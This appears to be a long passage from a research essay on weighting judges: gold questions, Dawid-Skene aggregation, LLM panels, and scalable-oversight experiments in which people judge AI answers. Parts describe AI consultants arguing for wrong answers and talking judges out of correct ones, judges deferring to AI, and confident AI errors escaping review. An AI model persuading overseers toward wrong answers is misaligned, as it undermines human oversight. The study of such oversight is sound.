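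In reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly divides proven forecasters into separate teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for questions that will take decades to resolve, because forecasters get feedback within days. The method needs rules that prevent collusion and lazy guessing. If everyone expects the other team to study the question carefully and report its best estimate, the best strategy is to do the same. This is no longer true when some people know something that they expect the others to have missed. If the company had a second panel with the same mix of reviewers, its median would be 80 per cent, and the three who knew about the flaw would score best by writing 80 per cent, even though they believe that number is wrong.

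Drazen Prelec and colleagues designed the "surprisingly popular" rule, published in 2017, for this situation. It selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted. In the example, the average predicted share of yes answers is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 per cent, but the actual share is 70. The share of no answers is therefore 30 per cent, against a predicted 13, so the rule correctly selects no. The three reviewers who knew about the flaw also knew that most people had missed it, so they predicted 80 per cent yes answers even though they answered no themselves.

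The rule cannot distinguish a well-informed minority from a mistaken one that knows its view is unusual. If there were no flaw and the three had misread a document, they could give the same answers, and the rule would again produce the answer "no". The argument for the rule depends on people starting from the same background beliefs and differing only in the evidence they have seen, which does not describe reviewers from rival schools of thought about AI well.

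All three methods fail if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose none of the ten reviewers knows about the flaw, all put the probability at 80 per cent, and all expect a unanimous yes. The panel would be wrong, but its scores would look excellent because every proxy penalty would be zero, a second panel with the same belief would predict the first one perfectly, and no answer would be surprisingly popular.

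The XPT's forecasts of AI progress show how this could happen. If the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent had been the proxy for the Olympiad question in 2022, someone who gave an AI a 50 per cent chance of winning gold in 2025 would have received a penalty of 0.23, and someone who agreed with the superforecasters would have received none. Scored against the actual result, the first person's penalty is 0.25 and the second's is 0.95.

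Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat such scores as a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict real outcomes. The evidence so far comes mostly from questions that resolved within months, where crowds are known to be accurate. Nobody has checked whether crowds are accurate about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants in the XPT overestimated how worried the others were, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts as another reason to prefer the sceptics. This is much better evidence that they misjudged the other participants' opinions than that they misjudged the risk.

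## Known-answer checks in data labelling and panels of AI models

Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems also test them by hiding seed questions, called gold questions or honeypots, among ordinary items. Labelling projects have many more workers and items than expert panels, so they provide better evidence on how many seeds an organiser needs and how far agreement between judges can replace them. But most gold questions are easy, so a good score may show only that the worker was paying attention.

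### Entry tests and hidden questions

Labelling firms test annotators before and during the work. Dataloop's *Create Honeypot Tasks* (2025) distinguishes qualification tasks, which assess annotators at the start, from honeypots, which measure their accuracy while they label real data. Kili Technology's *Honeypot overview* describes a score for how closely a person's labels match a trusted reference. A manager can use such scores to remove people, retrain them or give their labels less weight.

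In 2022, OpenAI gave contractors an entry test for work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using its researchers' opinions as the answer key. It chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which of the model's answers were better.

Entry tests can be more informative than the ratings workers earn on a platform. *LongEval* (2023) first recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had the site's "Master" qualification and an approval rate above 90 per cent. They scored 62 per cent on a yes-or-no test of spotting errors planted in summaries, while freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90 per cent. Writing experience is also a credential, but it is much closer to the task than an approval rate earned on tasks of any kind.

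Short hidden tests are imprecise. *Quality control*, a guide to the annotation tool Potato, gives example settings in which one item in 20 is a gold question and the software flags anyone who scores below 70 per cent after ten gold questions, or about 200 items in total. Under these settings, a labeller whose true accuracy is 80 per cent would be flagged 12 per cent of the time, while one whose true accuracy is 60 per cent would pass 38 per cent of the time. Someone guessing at random on yes-or-no items would pass 17 per cent of the time.

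Workers may also learn to recognise the gold questions. An example in the documentation of CVAT, a tool for labelling images and video, splits 100 frames into five jobs and adds two honeypots to each job from a set of three. Someone who did all five jobs would see each honeypot about three times. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers flag gold questions that come up repeatedly. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) used 11,290 different gold questions to prevent memorisation. The imaginary company could not do this with ten monitoring exercises, so it could test each reviewer only once.

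### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

The main alternative to gold questions is to compare labellers with one another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Its example is patient records, which different observers may fill in differently. The algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate everyone's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

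Suppose that raters A, B and C check 20 programs written by an AI model and say whether each one works:

| Votes of A, B and C | Number of programs | Probability that each works, after one round | Probability when the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| Yes, yes, no | 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Yes, no, yes | 2 | 90% | 95% |
| No, yes, yes | 1 | 64% | 28% |
| Yes, no, no | 1 | 36% | 72% |
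| No, yes, no | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| No, no, yes | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| No, no, no | 5 | 1% | 1% |

The first guess is the majority vote, by which ten programs work and ten fail. A agrees with the majority on nine of the ten programs in each group, and B and C on eight. The algorithm therefore estimates that A says yes to 90 per cent of working programs and 10 per cent of failing ones, and that B and C say yes to 80 and 20 per cent. For the program that only A rejected, the odds that it works are

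(0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) = 1.78,

or a probability of 64 per cent. This is the same arithmetic as the log-odds weights in the theory section, except that the accuracies come from agreement instead of seeds.

In the next round these probabilities replace the majority vote, and the estimates of B's and C's accuracy fall. The algorithm, described as "slow but sure" in Dawid and Skene's abstract, takes four rounds here to bring the probability below one half. The accuracy estimates settle at 95 per cent for A and 72 per cent for each of the other two, so A's vote outweighs theirs combined. A agrees with B on 14 programs and with C on 14, but B and C agree with each other on only 12. The simplest explanation is that A is usually right and the others make separate mistakes.

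Dawid-Skene can work well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators, three of whom label each item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7 per cent of the true labels, compared with 85.4 per cent for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by reliability. In a second simulation, annotators' error rates depended on the true answer. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1 per cent of the labels and the other two methods 79.4 per cent, because only Dawid-Skene estimates a separate error rate for each true answer.

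### When most raters share a mistake

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies independence as the key assumption of Dawid-Skene, meaning that for a given true answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 programs work, six fail obviously and four fail because of a subtle flaw. A always notices the flaw and B and C never do, but all three are right about everything else.

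B and C outvote A on the four flawed programs, so the algorithm's first guess is that 14 programs work. By that guess, B and C have made no mistakes, and A has wrongly rejected 4 of 14 working programs. Further rounds don't change these estimates, so A, the only perfect rater, gets the worst score. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". The estimated error rates fit the votes exactly, so checking how well the model fits would not reveal the problem.

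Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, found a shared bias in 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items. Every student tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could not have revealed this, but including a few items with known prices would have. In a second set of data, 386 people predicted the results of American football games and showed no shared bias, so an organiser cannot assume that a crowd has one.

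Gold questions can expose B and C only if some of the gold programs contain the subtle flaw. If a fifth of all programs have it, ten gold programs chosen at random will include at least one flawed program 89 per cent of the time. If the organiser picks only programs on which all three raters agreed, none will have the flaw, and B and C will get perfect scores.

### How many gold questions are enough

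Every gold question takes time that a labeller could have spent on a real item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance for numerical estimates. If each person answers L items, of which k are gold, and people differ only in how far they lean high or low, the average squared error on the real items is proportional to

(1/(L − k)) × (1 + 1/k).

The first factor grows as gold questions take up more time, and the second grows when there are too few of them to pin down each person's bias. The best number of gold questions, k, is roughly the square root of L, the number of items a person answers. For someone who answers 100 items, the best k is 9, and using either 1 or 50 would make the error about two thirds larger. If people also differ in how erratic they are, the best k rises to 15.

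An organiser who also learns from agreement on the real items needs fewer gold questions, about 5 in 100 if there are 400 real items. But this reduction depends on having the right model of people's errors. In one simulation where workers had biases that the model left out, the combined method needed gold questions for almost half of the items and still did worse than scoring people on gold questions alone. The simpler method is therefore safer when the organiser does not know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

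These results show how to divide a labeller's time between gold questions and real ones, assuming that the two are similar. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler ensured this in their tests on real data by choosing the gold questions at random from the same set. The imaginary company has one main target and few seeds, so it doesn't face this trade-off and should use as many good seeds as it can find.

### What gold questions select for

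Gold questions usually test how careful an annotator is. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study people who compare two answers from a language model and say which is better. They conclude that gold questions should look like ordinary items and have nearly certain answers. In one of their models, an annotator sometimes makes a real judgment and otherwise picks at random. If 95 per cent of careful people would prefer the first answer, a careful annotator matches the key 95 per cent of the time and a guesser does so 50 per cent of the time, a gap of 45 points. If careful people split 60 to 40, the gap is only 10 points, and an organiser would need more than 20 times as many questions to tell the two annotators apart.

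Items with nearly certain answers are therefore the efficient way to catch people who do not try. They reveal little about which of two careful people has better judgment, since both will get almost all of them right. In experiments on a paid survey site, Liu, Cai and colleagues found that their gold questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular answer. This is evidence that gold questions detect effort, the subject of the model, but it leaves open whether they detect expertise.

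Organisers can make gold questions even easier through the way they maintain them. For *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, researchers revised or removed gold questions that workers kept getting wrong and added ones on which all three annotators had agreed. Revising or removing questions is sensible if the answer key was wrong, but it risks losing hard questions that most workers get wrong. Adding questions based on agreement risks putting a mistake into the key if all three annotators made it.

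Few studies compare scores on known-answer questions with the quality of people's work on subjective or expert items. One of the best is *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), which screened workers for the task of evaluating document summaries. The entry test had 18 yes-or-no ratings and allowed one mistake. Of 200 experienced workers, 26 passed it and 12 also finished a longer trial. Eight of these completed the final task. Their agreement with one another was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

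On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores, with an uncertainty range of −0.61 to 0.65. The sample is too small to tell whether the test selected good judges or people who shared the same misunderstanding. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another only about as much as the screened workers did.

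*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a smaller case from a study of German TikTok comments about immigrants. The researchers excluded one annotator who passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (0.13 on a similar scale). The attention checks did not measure the cause of the disagreement, which could have been poor comprehension or a different view of what counts as negative.

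Better evidence may be hard to assemble from past work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in language-technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers described annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of the tasks but their training for only 18.7 per cent. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported quality checks less often than papers that used them to build a dataset. Researchers may have made checks they did not report, but others cannot learn from unreported checks.

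### Disagreement about values

Critics object that removing or down-weighting people who give unusual answers suppresses legitimate disagreement. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that many projects treat disagreement as noise when it reflects differences in experience or culture, and that workers who fear losing pay give the answers they think the client wants. They cite a study of toxic comments in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14 per cent of the verdicts.

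Gold questions can remove careful labellers for holding a minority view. If five of ten gold questions are disputed messages and the key follows the majority's view, a careful person who holds the minority view on all five and answers the other five correctly will score 50 per cent and fall below a threshold of 70. After enough such removals, the remaining labellers will agree with one another, and the project will look more reliable because it has lost the people who disagreed.

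Organisers can test people without testing their values. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its hidden checks only from posts on which annotators in every country had already agreed. The example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) used five checks: an instruction to pick a given answer, two repeated questions to test consistency, and two tweets on which the team expected no disagreement. The team discarded any batch of answers that failed two of these checks, which removed 12 per cent of its data.

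Another approach is to examine people's reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 annotators from a project intended to collect a wide range of preferences about AI answers. Annotators took attention tests in training and were asked to give written reasons for 28 per cent of the later annotations. Grounds for removal included repeated low-quality reasons, copied text and suspected use of AI to write the answers. Annotators could hold any preference and stay, but reviewers still had to decide which reasons were good enough.

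This reply answers the general objection, but it also limits what gold questions can do, because checks that avoid disputed items cannot show who judges those items well. Equal weights do not protect minorities either, because a majority vote discards the losing side's view however the organiser chose the voters. If a disagreement is about values, the organiser should report how opinion divides instead of producing a single label. The imaginary company could do the same for the amount of risk its reviewers would accept.

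### Cooke's weights for a panel of language models

AI models can answer thousands of seed questions cheaply, which removes the main practical limit on Cooke's method. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, July 2026) adapted the method to a panel of seven language models. Each model gave a probability for every possible answer to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds and the rest as targets.

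Their weights differ from those of the classical model. Each model's weight in a subject is proportional to

exp(average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer on each seed. This is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that typically gives the right answer 60 per cent gets twice the weight of one that gives it 30. The formula has no cut-off and no p-value. Because it uses an average, adding seeds makes the weights more precise without pushing them further apart, which avoids one of the objections to the classical model.

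The results on MMLU-Pro were as follows, where a confident error is a wrong answer given with a probability above 70 per cent:

| Method | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 87.97% | 3.29% |
| Separate weights for each subject | 87.78% | 1.82% |
| One set of weights for all subjects | 86.99% | 1.79% |
| Majority vote | 84.22% | 4.97% |
| Equal weights | 83.81% | 1.76% |

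On MMLU-Pro, weighting the models by performance was four percentage points more accurate than weighting them equally, as theory predicts for a panel whose members differ greatly. It did not beat the best single model on accuracy, but it made far fewer confident errors, as did equal weighting. On the easier MMLU, performance weighting was more accurate than the best single model, by 94.27 to 93.50 per cent.

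With separate weights for each subject, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 85.85 to 87.42 per cent as the number of seeds per subject increased from five to fifty. A single set of weights was more accurate with five seeds per subject, at 86.52 per cent, but reached only 86.78 per cent with fifty. Separate weights need enough seeds in every subject, as in the steel study.

The study does not test transfer, because its seeds and targets came from the same subjects of the same benchmark, divided at random. It resembles the cross-validation of old expert panels, with many more questions. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that the weights may not generalise if the seeds do not reflect the targets. The benchmarks are public, so some models may have been trained on the questions. A high seed score could then partly reflect memorised answers, which would not help on a question that nobody has answered.

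Models may share mistakes as well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene for combining language models with different biases. But models trained on similar data could easily share a bias, and the algorithm would then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy, as it did with B and C.

Known-answer checks for AI judges also need to include enough wrong answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models mark one another's answers to MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would also have scored 80.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84 per cent when judging those answers. Choi and colleagues calculate that correcting for Claude's mistakes would take about four times as many human-checked answers as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy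 directly.

One of Zheng and Zhang's experiments is closer to the imaginary company's problem. They combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Equal weights gave 67 per cent accuracy on the economics questions, one set of weights for all subjects gave 85, and separate weights for each subject gave 89. The separate weights worked because some of the seeds were about economics. If the researchers had taken seeds only from other subjects, the five artificial experts would have received high weights and kept those weights on the economics questions they got wrong.

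## Experiments with people judging AI answers

Scalable oversight researchers have run many experiments in which people judge an AI system's answers. Most compare ways of helping the judges and report averages. An organiser who wants to weight judges needs to know how much they differ and whether the differences last, but has to work out much of this from the published figures.

### The standard design

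The experimenters choose questions whose answers they know but which are hard for the judges. A layperson deciding whether an AI system is right about surgery stands in for an expert deciding whether a more capable system is right about something no human knows. The experimenters can score every judgment, so every question in such a study is a seed question.

Two early results were encouraging. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone, according to *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). In 2024 Khan and colleagues had AI models debate about texts that the judges could not see. Human judges in that study reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

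*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI is the stronger party, performance weights therefore have to give better results than both weighting the judges equally and accepting whatever the AI says.

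### Fact-checking with different kinds of help

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini had given users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer. The judges were raters from the website Prolific who had not been selected for skill at fact-checking.

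The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

In the first round, 475 raters worked without help. The average rater was right 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6 per cent and the AI 87.7 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority vote 71.3 per cent. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so that figure is probably slightly too high.

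Like Cooke's item weights, this rule bases a judge's influence on confidence about the particular item, and it has the same weakness. The AI correctly judged 92 per cent of the 1,638 sentences it kept, but no person would review the roughly 125 it got wrong. A company that let an AI system settle every safety question on which it was confident would never catch the system's confident mistakes.

In the second round, nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output and a tenth group saw none of it. The groups averaged 72 people. These are some of the results on the 280 hard sentences:

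| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

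(The figure of 45 per cent is a calculation from the others in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.)

Only the quotations clearly improved accuracy overall. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. In a further round, a majority vote of raters who saw the quotations correctly judged 84.5 per cent of the hard sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's own verdicts on the easier sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, the best result in the study.

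A rater's score therefore depends on the rater, the help provided, and how often the AI is right. If the imaginary company's reviewers will have an AI assistant when they judge the safety case, they should have the same assistant when they answer the seed questions, and it should be wrong on some of them.

Scores can also go out of date. By the third round the raters had more practice, and their average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, though some of that rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out. The quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Old seed scores will still rank people correctly only if practice helps everyone equally.

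Jain and colleagues do not report how much individual raters differed. Their analysis of the first round used up to 28 sentences from each rater. With that many, equally good raters' scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so a rater who scored 85 per cent could easily be no better than average. The researchers also asked raters how confident they were, but did not analyse the answers. Those answers could show whether trusting raters more when they are confident would work as it did for the AI.

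### Seeing the AI's answer first

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants in the 2022 study had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation, that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On factual questions, participants who got the right answer had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. This evidence is indirect, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern also did not appear on a reading task. If the explanation is right, a high score shows mainly that a judge can answer questions the model gets wrong, an advantage that shrinks as models become more accurate.

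Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with harder questions, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions and could chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time.

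The extended version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes this experiment more fully. The model had originally been wrong about one of each person's four questions, and participants got 72 of these 192 questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants caught it in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, so some of them did more than defer to the model.

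Accuracy was weakly correlated with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a test of logical deduction (0.15). Four questions measure a person's accuracy very poorly, so the true relationships could be stronger. Even so, these correlations don't justify replacing seed questions with a general reasoning test.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They gave an initial opinion, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew would be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The suggestions did not improve average accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert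 towards the right answer.

The participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if they would probably have found one had the answer been wrong, and people often wouldn't after 20 minutes of reading about an unfamiliar area of law. A reviewer who spends two weeks on a company's safety case and finds no flaw could make the same mistake.

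This experiment also provides the best evidence on how much judges differ. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten more people, who answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing any AI output. The last column shows the spread that luck alone would produce among equally good judges over 48 questions:

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
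| Saw GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Saw GPT-4's answer and suggestions | 73% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Saw no AI output | 73% | 12 points | 6 points |

Among people who saw the AI's answer, overall accuracy varied no more than expected by chance, because they tended to defer to the AI. GPT-4 was right about 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75 per cent, and anyone who usually agreed would score close to that. Weights based on these scores would therefore be almost entirely random.

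The scores of the ten people without AI varied widely. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Luck alone would produce a spread this wide in a group of ten less than one time in a thousand. Subtracting the part due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points in real ability, which is enough to make weighting worthwhile. However, this estimate comes from a small group that the researchers did not assign at random, and nobody tested whether the best two would have kept their advantage after reading GPT-4's answer.

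Even so, the comparison suggests that it would help to ask judges for their own answer before they see the AI's. The organiser can then score each judge's first and final answers to see who improves with the AI's help and who abandons a correct answer.

### Why overall accuracy can reward deference

Suppose one judge always accepts the AI's answer. A second judge accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. On seed questions where the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the first judge scores 75 per cent and the second scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5 per cent. Performance weights based on accuracy would favour the first judge, who adds no information to the AI's answer.

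Now suppose the AI is right about only half of the target questions. The first judge will be right 50 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. The second judge is more accurate whenever the AI is right less than about 71 per cent of the time, and only the second judge can ever warn the company of a mistake.

Giving a judge's yes and no separate weights, as in the theory section, avoids this problem, because the first judge's yes would get a weight of zero. Estimating these weights requires a reasonable number of wrong answers, which become scarcer as AI systems improve. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time, a random sample of 100 answers will include only about three mistakes. The organiser would have to collect mistakes deliberately or plant them, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the model's own.

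### Judging debates

Judges might defer less if they see an argument on each side. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 and 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half of whom were sceptical of those views. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy, called the consultant, argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

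Debates raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultations left it roughly unchanged (61.4 per cent before and 60.0 after). The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.23 compared with 0.34 after a consultation. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges did only slightly better.

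In the sessions with a consultant, when judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49 per cent of them still had the right answer at the end. An organiser who tested judges only on what they believed before hearing from the AI would miss how easily they can be talked out of a right answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A consultant again made no significant difference.

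They also tried several ways of pooling the judges' opinions after a debate. A simple vote was right for 45 of 72 groups (62.5 per cent), and a vote weighted by confidence was right for 47 (65.3 per cent). The difference of two groups could easily be luck. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

In this study, judgments made with at least 75 per cent confidence were 74.0 per cent accurate, compared with 61.3 per cent for all judgments. But in the forecasting study by Hanea and colleagues, people who gave narrower ranges were no more accurate. The two results are compatible because each of Carro and colleagues' judges saw only one debate, so the confident judgments may have come from better judges or from easier questions. Only the first explanation would justify giving a person more weight on the next question.

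Other experiments found less benefit from opposing arguments. Jain and colleagues' raters did no better when they saw a case for each verdict, although they had to read a lot of text and could not ask questions. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Results also depend on the comparison, because a consultant that is wrong half the time is easier to beat than an AI that gives its own best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using such a method had clearly beaten judges who just saw a frontier model's answer.

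### Finding errors in chains of reasoning

Many AI models now write out intermediate steps before answering, and an overseer may have to find the faulty one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in reasoning by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. The reasoning came in six formats, including these four:

| Format | Found the planted error | Reported an error where there was none |
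|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plan, then steps | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then steps | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People liked the plan best overall and most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, but plain steps gave the best results on both measures. The percentages are rough because each participant checked only one problem in the six formats and the researchers could not plant errors in every format for every subject. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that an organiser should not let reviewers choose a format by preference or compare scores from different formats.

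These chains averaged about four steps, far fewer than an advanced model may write on a hard problem. Longer chains also contain many errors that do not matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models often abandoned a mistaken line of thought or ignored its result, so most errors in individual steps did not affect the final answer. A reviewer who excels at finding faulty steps might therefore be poor at judging whether the conclusion is right. The organiser should test whichever of the two skills the target needs.

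Scoring each step separately can also mislead. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks suspect steps for people to check. About 44 per cent of its false alarms were on steps it had marked only because they followed from an earlier suspect step. A human reviewer who wrongly rejects an early step could likewise reject everything that depends on it. Counting each of those steps as a separate seed would count one mistake several times, the same problem Calleo found with seeds that share a common driver.

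### Judging alone and judging with an AI

Seed tests are simplest to run without an AI assistant, but people who judge well alone may not be the best judges when assisted. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people with a statistical model that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the tasks. They found that solving problems alone and solving them with an AI were distinct abilities. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a model that gave each person two abilities predicted results better than one that gave each person a single ability, by about five standard errors, which is strong evidence that the two abilities differ.

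People who were better at understanding others' perspectives also did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. The abilities to solve problems alone and with an AI can be distinct but still correlated, so a test of people working alone may keep some of its value. However, the participants were solving problems with the AI's help, and checking an AI's work for sabotage may require a third ability.

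Feedback might improve people's judgment of AI answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found tentative signs that people worked better with AI when they learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results in studies that gave such feedback and with worse results in studies that did not. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need feedback to develop skilled judgment. The company could therefore tell reviewers the answers after they complete a first set of seeds, so that they learn when to trust the assistant, and base the weights on a second set.

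### From easy items to hard ones

None of these experiments reports whether the people who judged easy items best also judged hard items best. That comparison would be the closest available test of transfer, because target questions are usually harder than seeds. Researchers could make it with some of the existing data.

An analyst would first sort the items by difficulty, using the other judges' results or the AI's confidence so that a judge's own answers do not affect the sorting. The next step is to score each judge separately on the easy and hard items and correlate the two sets of scores. Luck makes this correlation look weaker than it is, so the analyst has to correct it:

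true correlation ≈ observed correlation ÷ √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the easy and hard scores. Reliability is the share of the variation between judges that is not due to luck. The analyst can estimate it by splitting each set of items in half and checking how well the halves agree.

Suppose that 100 judges each answer 24 easy items and 24 hard ones, with average accuracies of 85 and 60 per cent, and that real ability has a standard deviation of 10 points on both. The reliabilities are then about 0.65 and 0.50, and a true correlation of 0.7 between the two abilities would appear as 0.40. Even after correction for unreliability, the 95 per cent range would run from about 0.4 to 1. A convincing estimate would need several hundred judges or many more items per judge.

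Deference to the AI could distort the result. Suppose that judges differ only in how often they accept the AI's answer, whether or not it is right. Someone who accepts 90 per cent of answers will be right about 90 per cent of the items the AI gets right and 10 per cent of those it gets wrong. For someone who accepts 60 per cent, the figures will be 60 and 40 per cent. If the AI gets most easy items right and most hard ones wrong, the judges who do best on easy items will do worst on hard ones. The analyst should therefore include both right and wrong AI answers at each level of difficulty and measure how well judges tell them apart.

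Recchia and colleagues' public data are probably the best place to start, because each of the 106 people judged 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones. These people hardly varied in overall accuracy, but they may have varied more in their ability to recognise wrong answers. Jain and colleagues had far more raters, but each judged only about four of the hard sentences in the first round. Rahman and colleagues' data are also public, though their judges averaged fewer than nine sessions of each kind. Carro and colleagues' data cannot be used for this, since each person judged only one debate.

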